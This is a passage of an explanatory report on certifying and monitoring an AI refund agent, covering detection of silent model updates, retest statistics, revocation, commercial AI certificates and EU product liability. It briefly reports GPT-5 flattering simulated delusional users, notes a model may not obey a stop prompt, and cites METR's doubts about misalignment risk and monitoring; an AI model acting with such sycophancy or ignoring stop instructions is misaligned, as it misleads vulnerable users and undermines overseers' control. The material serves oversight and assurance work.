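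*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports tests of ChatGPT-5 in long conversations with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. In August 2025, the model showed about ten times as much harmful behavior, such as flattery, as helpful behavior. In October, through the same API, the ratio was roughly reversed. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts and a GPT-5 model as the judge, but ChatGPT-4o's results hardly changed between the same dates.

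*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that the provider can use the ChatGPT-5 name for updated versions. It also cites tests from 2023 in which an unchanged version's answers differed from its earlier ones 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. An issuer should measure this background variation before treating a small difference as a change in the model.

Some providers announce changes to their models, and the issuer can require the shop to forward these notices. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) retired its V4-Flash model and redirected requests for it to the newer V4.1-Flash. It planned to do the same with V4-Pro but, according to the AI company Yotta Labs (2026), dropped the plan before the deadline.

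To find unannounced changes, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 endpoints, each one model at one provider. They recorded the log probabilities of the reply's first token. Because these fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, the researchers flagged only large jumps between one day's average and the next. In over four months they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, about one endpoint in five would change during a three-month certificate. The rate varied widely by provider, with nine changes on Fireworks' 14 endpoints and none on OpenAI's 19. When the researchers asked about earlier suspected changes, Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly but would not give details.

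*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the output text, which is useful because only 23% of the reachable endpoints on a large marketplace returned log probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which two first tokens are tied at temperature zero, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 low-priced endpoints showed lasting changes. One of these matches a notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, so the shop could easily afford them. Neither method shows whether the change made the agent worse, so an alert justifies testing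 again but not yet revoking the certificate.

The software around a model can also change while the model stays the same. Anthropic traced a March and April 2026 decline in Claude Code, its coding agent, to three product changes. One was a system prompt instruction to be less wordy, which made the code worse. The company removed it after four days. At first, Anthropic's tests did not reproduce the problems users reported. InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were using different builds from the public, and that the tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Comparing hashes of the system prompt would have shown immediately that it had changed, but only a larger test could have shown that the change did harm.

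### When to test again

The simplest policy is a fixed expiry date. The payment company only has to check the date, but the certificate can become false the day after the issuer signs it. Frequent tests shorten the time a false certificate can go undetected. AIUC-1, for example, requires them every quarter.

The issuer can instead require a new test whenever the manifest changes or an API check raises an alert. Each test of the refund agent takes at least 2,995 fresh conversations, and the chance of error grows with repeated testing. If the shop released a new version every month, and each one failed in exactly 0.1% of conversations, there would be a 46% chance that at least one of the twelve passed. For 95% confidence in all twelve versions together, each would need about 5,480 clean conversations.

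A third policy is to approve some changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that contain AI, under its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). A plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The guidance specifies when a change still needs a new application.

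A plan for the refund agent might look like this:

| Change | What has to happen first |
|---|---|
| Rewording a help page without changing the policy | The shop signs a new manifest, and the certificate discloses that the failure rate comes from the earlier wording |
| Moving the return deadline to anywhere between 30 and 60 days | The issuer updates the definition of a failure and finds none in 2,995 fresh conversations |
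| A new model, a new tool or a higher refund cap | The issuer tests the agent again and issues a new certificate |

The plan must state the pass mark in advance. It covers only foreseen changes that the shop controls, so it does not replace the API checks.

### Comparing versions with AgentAssay

Bhardwaj designed AgentAssay to test whether a new version of an agent is worse than the old one. For a single version, it computes a 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The version passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. If the required rate is 85% and an agent succeeds in 90% of its runs, the result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 runs and a pass after 200.

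When AgentAssay compares two versions, the new one fails if its success rate is lower by a statistically significant amount and the drop is at least a chosen size, δ. It passes if there is no significant drop and the test was large enough that it would probably have detected one. This second condition matters because a test of ten runs will rarely find a significant drop, however bad the new version is. The number of runs needed for each version is

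n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² × [p_b(1 − p_b) + p_c(1 − p_c)] ÷ δ²

where p_b and p_c are the old and new success rates, α is the permitted chance of a false alarm, β is the permitted chance of missing a real drop, and each z is the matching point on the normal curve. With α at 5% and β at 10%, detecting a drop from 90% to 87% takes about 1,930 runs of each version. For the refund agent, detecting a rise in failures from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 8,500. Testing only the new version against the 0.1% limit can take as few as 2,995, so the issuer of this certificate has little reason to compare versions at all.

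To reduce the cost, AgentAssay can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In experiments with four models and three kinds of task, this cut the number of runs from 100 to 22 and the average cost of a check from $0.287 to $0.064. But the success rate stayed at 100%, so the experiments did not test whether stopping early would miss a drop. AgentAssay can also reduce each run to a "fingerprint", a list of numbers describing features such as tool use and output structure. Comparing fingerprints detected changes in behavior 86% of the time (79% in another part of the paper), whereas comparing success rates detected none. Bhardwaj had not yet run the experiments with deliberately damaged agents, so it is unclear how many of the detected changes would matter to a customer. The paper also reports a saving of 100% from reusing stored runs, but Bhardwaj acknowledges that stored runs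 of the old version cannot show how a new one behaves, so an issuer could not re-test an updated agent for free.

### Counting failures without false alarms

At the certified rate of 0.1%, 10,000 audited conversations should contain about 10 forbidden refunds. At that rate, 18 or more would occur only about 1.4% of the time, so 18 forbidden refunds are good evidence that the rate has risen above the limit. This holds if the shop chose the sample size in advance and checks the count once.

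Only about 274 conversations a day end in a refund, so the shop could audit all its traffic. Suppose it does, and every morning it counts the failures in the latest 10,000 conversations. That set is entirely new every four days, which gives about 91 separate chances of a false alarm in a year. An agent exactly at the limit would have a 73% chance of setting off at least one false alarm, and the checks on the days in between would raise that further.

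*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that sequential tests avoid this problem because they remain valid under continuous monitoring. The shop can adapt the betting method that Bhardwaj and colleagues use for certification by betting that the agent has become worse. The shop starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on a failure rate of 0.3% against the certified 0.1%. Each forbidden refund triples the money (0.003 ÷ 0.001), and each clean conversation multiplies it by about 0.998 (0.997 ÷ 0.999). If the true rate is 0.1% or less, the chance that the money ever reaches $70 is at most 1 in 70, or 1.4%, however often the shop looks.

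The sequential test needs stronger evidence at any one moment. After 10,000 conversations, it takes 23 failures to reach $70, compared with 18 for the single check. But it can stop sooner. If the failure rate has been 0.3% from the start, the money reaches $70 after an average of 3,300 to 4,100 conversations, or about a day and a half of traffic.

A long-running bet reacts slowly because its money shrinks while the agent behaves well. After 100,000 conversations at a 0.1% failure rate, so little would be left that a rise to 0.3% would take nearly four more weeks to show. The shop can solve this by dividing the dollar into 365 parts and starting a new bet with one part every morning. It raises the alarm when the bets together reach $70. The chance of a false alarm over the year is still at most 1.4%, and a tripled failure rate now takes about three days to detect. *Which Loans, Not How Many*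 (2026) uses restarts for a similar purpose in monitoring credit-risk models.

Other sequential tests measure different things. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) bounds the probability of a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. *WATCH* (2025) tests for changes in the data that reach a deployed system, which could alert the shop to January's gift cards before the failures add up. But it may also raise an alarm over a harmless change, whereas the refund count depends only on the failures that the certificate limits.

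### Withdrawing the certificate

Only the issuer should be able to revoke the certificate, because it signed the claims and is responsible for them. The certificate's terms should require the shop to report changes and alarms to the issuer. The payment company can stop accepting the agent's refunds without anyone's permission. Since an alarm can be false, the issuer can suspend the certificate while it investigates, then reinstate or revoke it.

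As with a signing certificate, the issuer has to choose the date from which the revocation applies. Suppose the provider replaced the model on 1 March and the audit detected the change on 5 March. If the issuer revokes the certificate from 5 March, four days of refunds by an untested model will still appear certified. Hourly API checks would help the issuer find the right date.

The issuer can publish a signed and dated list of suspended and revoked certificates to inform relying parties, and put the list's address in each certificate. The payment company's software checks the list before accepting a refund, or at regular intervals. At a failure rate of 0.3%, the agent makes about eight forbidden refunds a day, worth up to $1,600. A payment company that checks once a day could lose that much after a revocation, while one that checks every hour could lose about $70. If an attacker is exploiting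 the agent, the loss could reach the daily cap of $20,000. The payment company must also decide what to do when it cannot reach the list. If it keeps accepting refunds, an attacker can delay the effect of a revocation by blocking the connection. If it refuses them, a fault at the issuer stops all the agent's refunds. Alternatively, the issuer can sign certificates that last only a day and renew them automatically, so that a withdrawn certificate expires within a day without anyone checking a list.

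When the revocation takes effect, the agent will be in the middle of some conversations, about 19 on average if each lasts ten minutes. The payment company should block new refunds in its own software, because an instruction to stop is only another prompt, which the model may not follow. If its ledger shows a refund as reserved but not yet paid, the company should either pay it in full or release the reserved amount, so that no customer is paid twice or left with a refund that was logged but never paid. The shop then passes each open conversation to a person, along with the transcript and a list of the actions already completed. If the shop later lets the agent handle exchanges, it should decide in advance where the agent can safely stop, because an agent that stops after canceling the old order and before placing the new one leaves the customer with no order.

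## Reading the certificates now on sale

Vendors can already buy certificates and audit reports under schemes such as AIUC-1, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2. If the refund agent's vendor sends one to the payment company, the company has to work out what the assessor examined and concluded. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, warn that even a rigorous evaluation can offer little insight if its authors report it selectively or obscurely. They propose that every evaluation come with a description of its context. A reader can look for much the same information in a certificate:

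| Item | What the payment company should ask | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which model, prompt, tools and permissions did the assessor examine? | The document names only a company or a product |
| Claim | What exactly did the issuer conclude? | Words such as "safe" or "trusted" without a definition |
| Evidence | How many tests of each kind did the agent take, and how many did it fail? | A total number of tests and nothing else |
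| Exclusions | Which risks and optional requirements did the assessor leave out? | No list of exclusions |
| Issuer's interests | Who wrote the standard, ran the tests and gains from a pass? | One company in several of these roles |
| Date | When was the last test, and which version of the standard applied? | Only an expiry date |

A press release may answer none of these questions, so the payment company should ask for the report behind the certificate.

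### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 comes closer to a behavioral certificate than ISO/IEC 42001 or SOC 2, because it includes tests of the agent itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in 2025. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to an international body that monitors the financial system, reprints the standard's 51 requirements:

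| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Prevent one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Prevent the agent from exceeding its authorized privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Have outside experts test the agent's tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of the agent's actions |
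| Society | 2 | Guard against catastrophic misuse |

The standard requires testing at least every three months. These tests must cover tool calls, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, hallucinations and any other risks the vendor has defined. The standard also calls for quarterly adversarial testing, including attempts at prompt injection.

AIUC's submission uses an unauthorized refund as an example. The vendor would show the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits, and the records of tool calls. A tester would then try to make the agent take unauthorized actions. Human approval of sensitive actions is optional. AIUC lets the institution using the agent decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and none of the 51 requirements sets a maximum failure rate.

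An AIUC-1 audit can therefore give the payment company useful evidence about the $200 cap, which is an enforced limit. It gives less evidence about gift cards, where the shop depends on the model following its prompt. The vendor writes the list of risks specific to its agent, and if that list omits gift-card refunds, the testers may never try to get one.

Several organizations share the work:

1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify.
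2. AIUC's staff help the vendor fix gaps in its policies, practices and software, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard.
3. AIUC runs the technical tests.
4. An audit firm that AIUC has accredited, and that the vendor has picked, examines the evidence. Sensiba, one of these firms, says the auditor also writes the final report.
5. AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate.

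Fin, which holds the certificate for its customer service agent, says in its guide *AIUC-1 Certification* that the whole process takes roughly 4 to 10 weeks. The certificate is valid for 12 months, as long as the tests continue at least every three months.

### What a pass shows

In its submission, AIUC makes the modest and accurate claim that certification ordinarily shows conformity with specified criteria and should not imply a guarantee of safety. Some of the marketing goes further. BSI, which audits companies' controls for AIUC-1, says in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that the certificate helps organizations demonstrate that their agents are "safe, secure, and reliable enough for real-world enterprise deployment." A buyer could easily read that as a claim about how rarely the agent fails, which the requirements do not address.

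The accounting firm KPMG, one of the best-known holders of AIUC-1 certification, announced in August that it had provided "independent validation of security, reliability and governance controls" for aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews the firm's staff to collect their expertise (KPMG, 2026). The announcement also named Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as holders. It identified the product but not the model version, prompt or tools, so a reader could not tell whether the aIQ Capture in use at a later date was the version AIUC had tested.

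KPMG's agent went through more than 900 technical tests, covering hallucinations, prompt injection, content safety and other risks. According to CFO Dive, KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She also said that certification does not "eliminate or provide immunity from risks." Neither account gives the number of failed tests, and the absence of critical or major vulnerabilities does not rule out minor ones. If the refund agent had a similar result, the payment company would need to know whether the tester counted a forbidden $150 refund as a major vulnerability, a minor one or not a vulnerability at all.

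Even a perfect score on 900 tests would support only a weak bound. If all 900 had been independent refund conversations drawn from the shop's records, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.33%, or about 3,300 forbidden refunds a year. If only 60 of them had included an attempt to obtain a forbidden refund, the upper bound for such attempts would be about 5%. And because many of these tests are deliberate attacks, we can't use their results to bound the failure rate for ordinary customers from above or below.

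ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, reports a larger total of 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, or an average of about 417 per category. If an agent passed every test in a category of that size, the upper bound on its failure rate there would be about 0.7%. The standard's controls call for vendors to keep records of each test's scope and results, so a certificate holder should be able to tell a buyer how many tests of each kind its agent took and failed.

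Holders also often announce that they are the first of their kind to be certified. KPMG is the first Big Four accounting firm, ElevenLabs is the first voice AI company, and Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, describes BlackLine as the first "agentic financial operations platform." Each claim depends mostly on how narrowly the company defines its field.

### What a pass leaves out

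AIUC-1's optional requirements include flagging high-risk outputs for human review and letting users stop or redirect the agent while it works. When the audit software company Fieldguide (2026) announced its certificate, its technology chief said that traceability, human oversight and guardrails are at the core of its agents, and that this is "what AIUC-1 certifies." Fieldguide may well have chosen the optional requirements, but a buyer can't infer human oversight from the certificate alone, because another vendor could earn the same certificate without most of that oversight.

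Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* advises buyers to check what testing stands behind the safety and society domains, since they involve judgment and a vendor can sometimes satisfy them with documentation. The wording of the society domain supports this concern, because both of its requirements are to "implement or document" guardrails. The concern is weaker for the safety domain, where three of the 12 requirements call for tests by outside experts.

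Another gap is that the agent can change between tests. AIUC-1 requires the vendor to document which changes need formal approval, and to test those changes internally before deployment. The standard's example of such a change is one that shifts performance on the vendor's tests by 10%. If the refund agent's forbidden refunds rose from 0.1% to 0.3% of conversations, its success rate would fall only from 99.9% to 99.7%, far less than 10%.

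Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit and recommends asking for the latest quarterly results. The buyer should also check which release of the standard the auditor used, because AIUC revises it during the year. Earlier in 2026, AIUC merged two requirements into others.

### Who gains from a pass

Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, raises three concerns about the scheme's independence. The standard does not define "AI agent," so the vendor decides what counts as one, which agent to certify, and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor, and an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be less thorough. Most seriously, AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict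 of interest at every step, and compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

In its July submission, AIUC disclosed a commercial interest in third-party assurance and proposed a definition of an AI agent. But a definition would not stop a vendor from certifying its most cautious agent and advertising the certificate alongside its other agents.

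AIUC's founders reply that the insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would fall on AIUC. This distinguishes AIUC from the rating agencies, which did not insure the bonds they rated. The strength of the incentive depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. A company that sells policies on commission for another insurer has less to lose than one that pays claims from its own capital. The incentive also applies only to insured agents and insured losses, and a growing startup may care more about this year's sales than about claims that arrive years later. AIUC could strengthen its case by publishing how many applicants fail and how often certified agents cause losses.

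AIUC also helps vendors before testing them, which raises a separate problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that an evaluator's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped design the controls it reviews. Desai runs Schellman, the first auditor that AIUC accredited, and was writing about AI audits in general. But the concern applies to AIUC if its staff help a vendor build a safeguard and then test it. The outside auditor provides some protection, but it does not run the technical tests.

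AIUC warned in its submission that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence." AIUC runs the technical tests for the whole scheme, so any kind of failure its tests miss could go unnoticed in every certified agent.

A payment company therefore has to judge AIUC's tests by the methods and results in the report, not by the fact that a third party ran them. This does not imply that the tests are lax.

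### ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organization uses to govern its AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first spends a day or two reviewing documents and meeting the people in charge. In the second stage, typically 4 to 12 weeks later, the auditor tests whether the organization manages its AI risks effectively in practice.

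If the shop held this certificate, the payment company could expect the shop to have someone responsible for the refund agent and a procedure for handling its mistakes. The certificate wouldn't show how many mistakes the agent makes, because even a well-run shop can have an unreliable agent, at least until it catches the problem through its procedures.

ISO/IEC 42001 auditors have more independent oversight than AIUC-1 auditors. According to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a separate international standard sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of the bodies that certify AI management systems. National accreditation bodies check these certifiers. BSI, for example, holds accreditation from three such bodies for its ISO/IEC 42001 work. For AIUC-1, AIUC itself accredits BSI and the other auditors.

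SOC 2 is a report, not a certificate. An independent certified public accountant (CPA) examines an organization's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the American Institute of CPAs. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

For the refund agent, a SOC 2 report might show that only authorized employees could change the prompt and that the shop logged every change. Every SOC 2 report has to cover security, but the organization chooses which other categories to include. The optional category closest to the payment company's concern is processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes transactions completely, accurately and with authorization. The payment company should check whether the shop included it.

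The AICPA is revising SOC 2 and will accept comments on its draft criteria until January 15, 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). It has also proposed new criteria for how an organization describes its system in the report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The CPA's opinion covers only the system described, so if the description includes the shop's website and databases but omits the agent, the opinion does not apply to the agent.

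| Scheme | Subject | What the payment company can learn | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | A named agent and the controls around it | Whether the vendor met the requirements, and how the agent did in AIUC's tests | The numbers of tests and failures, and the exact configuration |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organization's management of AI | Whether somebody is responsible for risks and follows a procedure | Any test of the agent |
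| SOC 2 | The organization's controls over a described system | Whether controls on access, changes and similar matters were well designed and, in Type 2, worked | Any test of the model's decisions |

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that they call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. Desai explains that it pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification, including the quarterly tests. A buyer would learn about both the organization and the agent, which is more useful than learning about only one. But "comprehensive" is an overstatement, since neither part includes a bound on the failure rate.

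### Reasonable and limited assurance

Accountants state how much work supports a conclusion by giving a level of assurance. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the accountant gathers enough evidence to state a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant does less, mostly asking questions and looking for inconsistencies, and reports only whether anything suggested a problem. Applied to the refund agent's limits, the two conclusions might read:

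> Reasonable: In our opinion, the shop's controls on refunds operated effectively from January to June.

A limited assurance conclusion might read, "Nothing came to our attention that causes us to believe that the shop's controls on refunds did not operate effectively from January to June."

The second sentence is much weaker than the first, because an accountant who asked only a few questions could truthfully sign it. SOC 2 examinations give reasonable assurance. KPMG's statement that testers found no major vulnerabilities has the negative form, though it is not a formal assurance conclusion, so its value also depends on how hard the testers looked.

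Neither level corresponds to a number such as 95% confidence. An accountant could give reasonable assurance that the shop reviews every complaint about a refund, and the agent could still make 1,000 forbidden refunds a year.

"Limited assurance" can mean something else in AI auditing. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes assurance levels proposed by Averi, an institute founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage. The levels run from limited to very high, and at each higher level the auditor gets more access and makes a more comprehensive assessment. A report that offers "limited assurance" should therefore state whose definition it uses.

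### Audits of frontier developers

The shop rents its model from a developer, so the payment company also depends on that developer. On September 29, 2026, the White House released an accord with some of the largest AI companies. According to Desai, it calls on developers to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether those controls work. An independent committee of the developer's board is to oversee the findings and the developer's response to them.

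Desai mainly criticizes the accord for not defining who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigor. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts, and independent checks on the auditors' own work. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor also asks for rules, partly to protect careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Both would benefit from rules that favor established firms, but they are right that these rules are missing. Manheim, Martin and colleagues had already argued in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025) that existing approaches to AI auditing are insufficient and can even be harmful.

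An audit's scope matters as well as the auditor's independence. Bogen's *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* classifies audits by both. A fully independent auditor who examines one narrow control may tell a reader less than an internal team that examines the whole system.

Illinois has gone further than the accord by legally requiring audits. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. Readers will need to check what each audit claims as well as who conducted it, because a finding that a developer follows its own safety procedures doesn't establish that its models pose a low risk.

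METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, took on the harder question in October 2026, when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment," and was not confident that its own methods would have revealed a higher risk.

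A summary that said "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be accurate but misleading, because it would leave out that the evidence was too weak to settle the matter and that the reason for the low risk could disappear with a more capable model. METR also disclosed that examples withheld from the public version had led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not check those examples, but they at least learned that the missing evidence was unfavorable.

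An issuer could describe the refund agent in the same way:

> We found no forbidden refunds in a random sample of 2,995 conversations from last quarter. Our best guess is that the agent makes fewer than 300 a year, because it also passed a separate set of difficult gift-card requests. At 95% confidence, the random sample alone supports only an upper limit of 0.1%, or 1,000 a year, if the mix of conversations stays the same.

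## Who is liable when a certified agent does harm

Who pays when the refund agent goes wrong depends on the contracts, the kind of harm, the country, and how the agent deviated, so the certificate alone is not enough to determine it. The agent may have broken an enforced limit, failed more often than the certified rate, or made one of the failures that the rate allows for.

### Three deviations and who answers for them

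For the shop's own losses, the likely answers are:

| Deviation | Model provider | Shop | Issuer | Customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $250 refund gets past the $200 cap | No, because the cap should hold whatever the model outputs | Only if it weakened the cap or opened a way around it | Yes, if it certified the cap without testing it | Usually has to return the excess |
| Forbidden refunds reach 3 in 1,000 conversations | If it broke a promise not to change the model | Bears the loss unless somebody else is at fault | If its test was careless | Only for refunds obtained by fraud |
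| The agent refunds one $150 gift card | No | Bears the loss | No, because the certificate was true | Usually has to repay, if the shop asks |

The table omits the party mainly at fault in the first case. The payment company runs the software that applies the cap, so the shop would claim under its contract with that company. The relying party would then be responsible for the failure of a limit it relied on.

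In the second case, the shop has to find out why the rate rose. The manifest's hashes and the API checks can help show whether the shop or the provider changed the agent. The issuer's defense that it tested carefully and was unlucky is plausible only if the excess is small. An agent that fails in 0.12% of conversations has a 2.7% chance of getting through 2,995 without a failure. At 0.3%, the chance is about 1 in 8,000, so either something changed after the test or the test was flawed.

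Contracts can move these losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. But a contract binds only its parties, and an agent can also harm other people.

### Product liability in the European Union

Under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, and its preamble includes AI systems and programs used over the cloud as software.

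A manufacturer can be a company that develops a product for its own use or puts its name on somebody else's. So a shop that builds its own agent is both manufacturer and deployer, and the model provider is probably the manufacturer of a component. If the shop and the model provider are both liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other. The directive does not list certifiers as liable parties, and a certifier would risk liability under it only if its seal made it look like the manufacturer.

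Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of private data. Purely financial loss and breaches of privacy do not count by themselves, although other laws may cover them. So the directive gives no claim to a shop whose agent issues a forbidden refund, or to a customer whose address is leaked.

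Suppose instead that a customer reports an electric blanket that arrived with a bare wire. The agent accepts the damage claim and tells her that she can safely use the blanket until the courier collects it. The blanket sets fire to her bedroom. If she sues the shop as the agent's manufacturer, the case might go like this:

1. She presents facts that make her claim plausible, such as the saved conversation and the fire brigade's report.
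2. The court orders the shop to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That could include the logs, the manifest and the test report behind the certificate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the shop to present the evidence in a form that she can understand.
3. She has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court presumes a defect if the shop withholds the evidence. It does the same if the agent obviously malfunctioned, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
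4. If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the fire, is likely. She does not have to explain how the model works.
5. The shop can rebut any of these presumptions or prove that an exemption applies.

The maker of the blanket may also be liable, but that does not reduce what the shop owes her. The shop might owe her less if she was careless in plugging in a blanket with a bare wire.

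A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. The shop could object that the preamble excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, and that the agent only gave her bad information. She could answer that her complaint is about the software that produced the information. The European Union's lawmakers also wrote that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behavior remains liable for harm that behavior causes. Her argument seems stronger, but the courts have not decided the point yet.

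### Updates after the sale

Under the European Union's rules, the maker of an ordinary kettle can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. Software makers often cannot use this defense, because it does not apply to defects that come from software within the manufacturer's control, from its updates, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it.

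If the provider's silent update caused the advice about the blanket, the provider could not use the defense. The shop probably couldn't either, because it agreed to run its agent on a model that somebody else updates.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it into use, becomes its manufacturer. If the shop had bought a finished refund agent and added a tool for advising on electrical repairs, the shop would probably have become the manufacturer, though it would not be liable for defects in the parts it left unchanged. A change must be larger to count as a substantial modification than to affect the certificate. For example, correcting a spelling error in the prompt changes the manifest's hash but is not a substantial modification.

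### Why a certificate is no full defense

The refund agent's certificate would not help the shop much in the blanket case, because it covers only forbidden refunds. Even a certificate that covered dangerous advice would not be a complete defense. According to the preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and manufacturers cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A published failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is much the same kind of warning.

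One exemption covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced knowledge available at the time. A test without failures does not show that a defect was undiscoverable, since a larger test, or one with more questions about electrical goods, might have revealed it. Another exemption covers defects that result from obeying the law, but a voluntary certificate is not a legal requirement.

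The hardest question is whether one bad reply proves a defect when the agent stays within its certified rate. A factory that makes one faulty kettle in a million is liable for that kettle, however good its quality control. But every copy of an agent is the same, so its defenders could argue that a rare bad reply is like the remaining risk of a sound design. The customer would reply that the public expects no agent to recommend a bare wire. She probably has the stronger case, because defectiveness under the directive depends on the safety people can expect, not on how careful the manufacturer was.

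A good test report can still help the shop rebut a presumption of defect. The shop may also have to disclose the report, and a claimant will look for the kinds of conversation the tester left out.

### European law in December 2026

Each member state must write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. In Germany, the new rules will apply to apps and AI from December 9 (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

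An injured person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. If a country is late in putting the directive into national law, its courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but the injured person may not get all of the new rights.

National laws will also differ in places. Reed Smith notes that Finland will not allow the defense that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden may make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult.

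The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault easier to prove in claims over AI, including claims for losses that product liability does not cover. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagreed in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

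The AI Act regulates AI systems but does not itself provide compensation for harm. Authorities began enforcing it, along with new transparency rules, on August 2, 2026 (EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026)). The shop must now make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI. The Act's stricter requirements for high-risk systems, which the Commission proposed postponing in November 2025, would probably not apply to a refund agent. Where they do apply, violating a requirement meant to prevent the harm in question can lead a court to presume that the system was defective.

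### Negligence and a chatbot's false promise

Courts in the United States and Canada can hold a company liable for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care. In the United States, sellers of defective products can also face strict liability, which applies even if they took reasonable care. It generally does not extend to businesses that only provide a service, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old user. The claims could concern the app's design but not the ideas its characters expressed.

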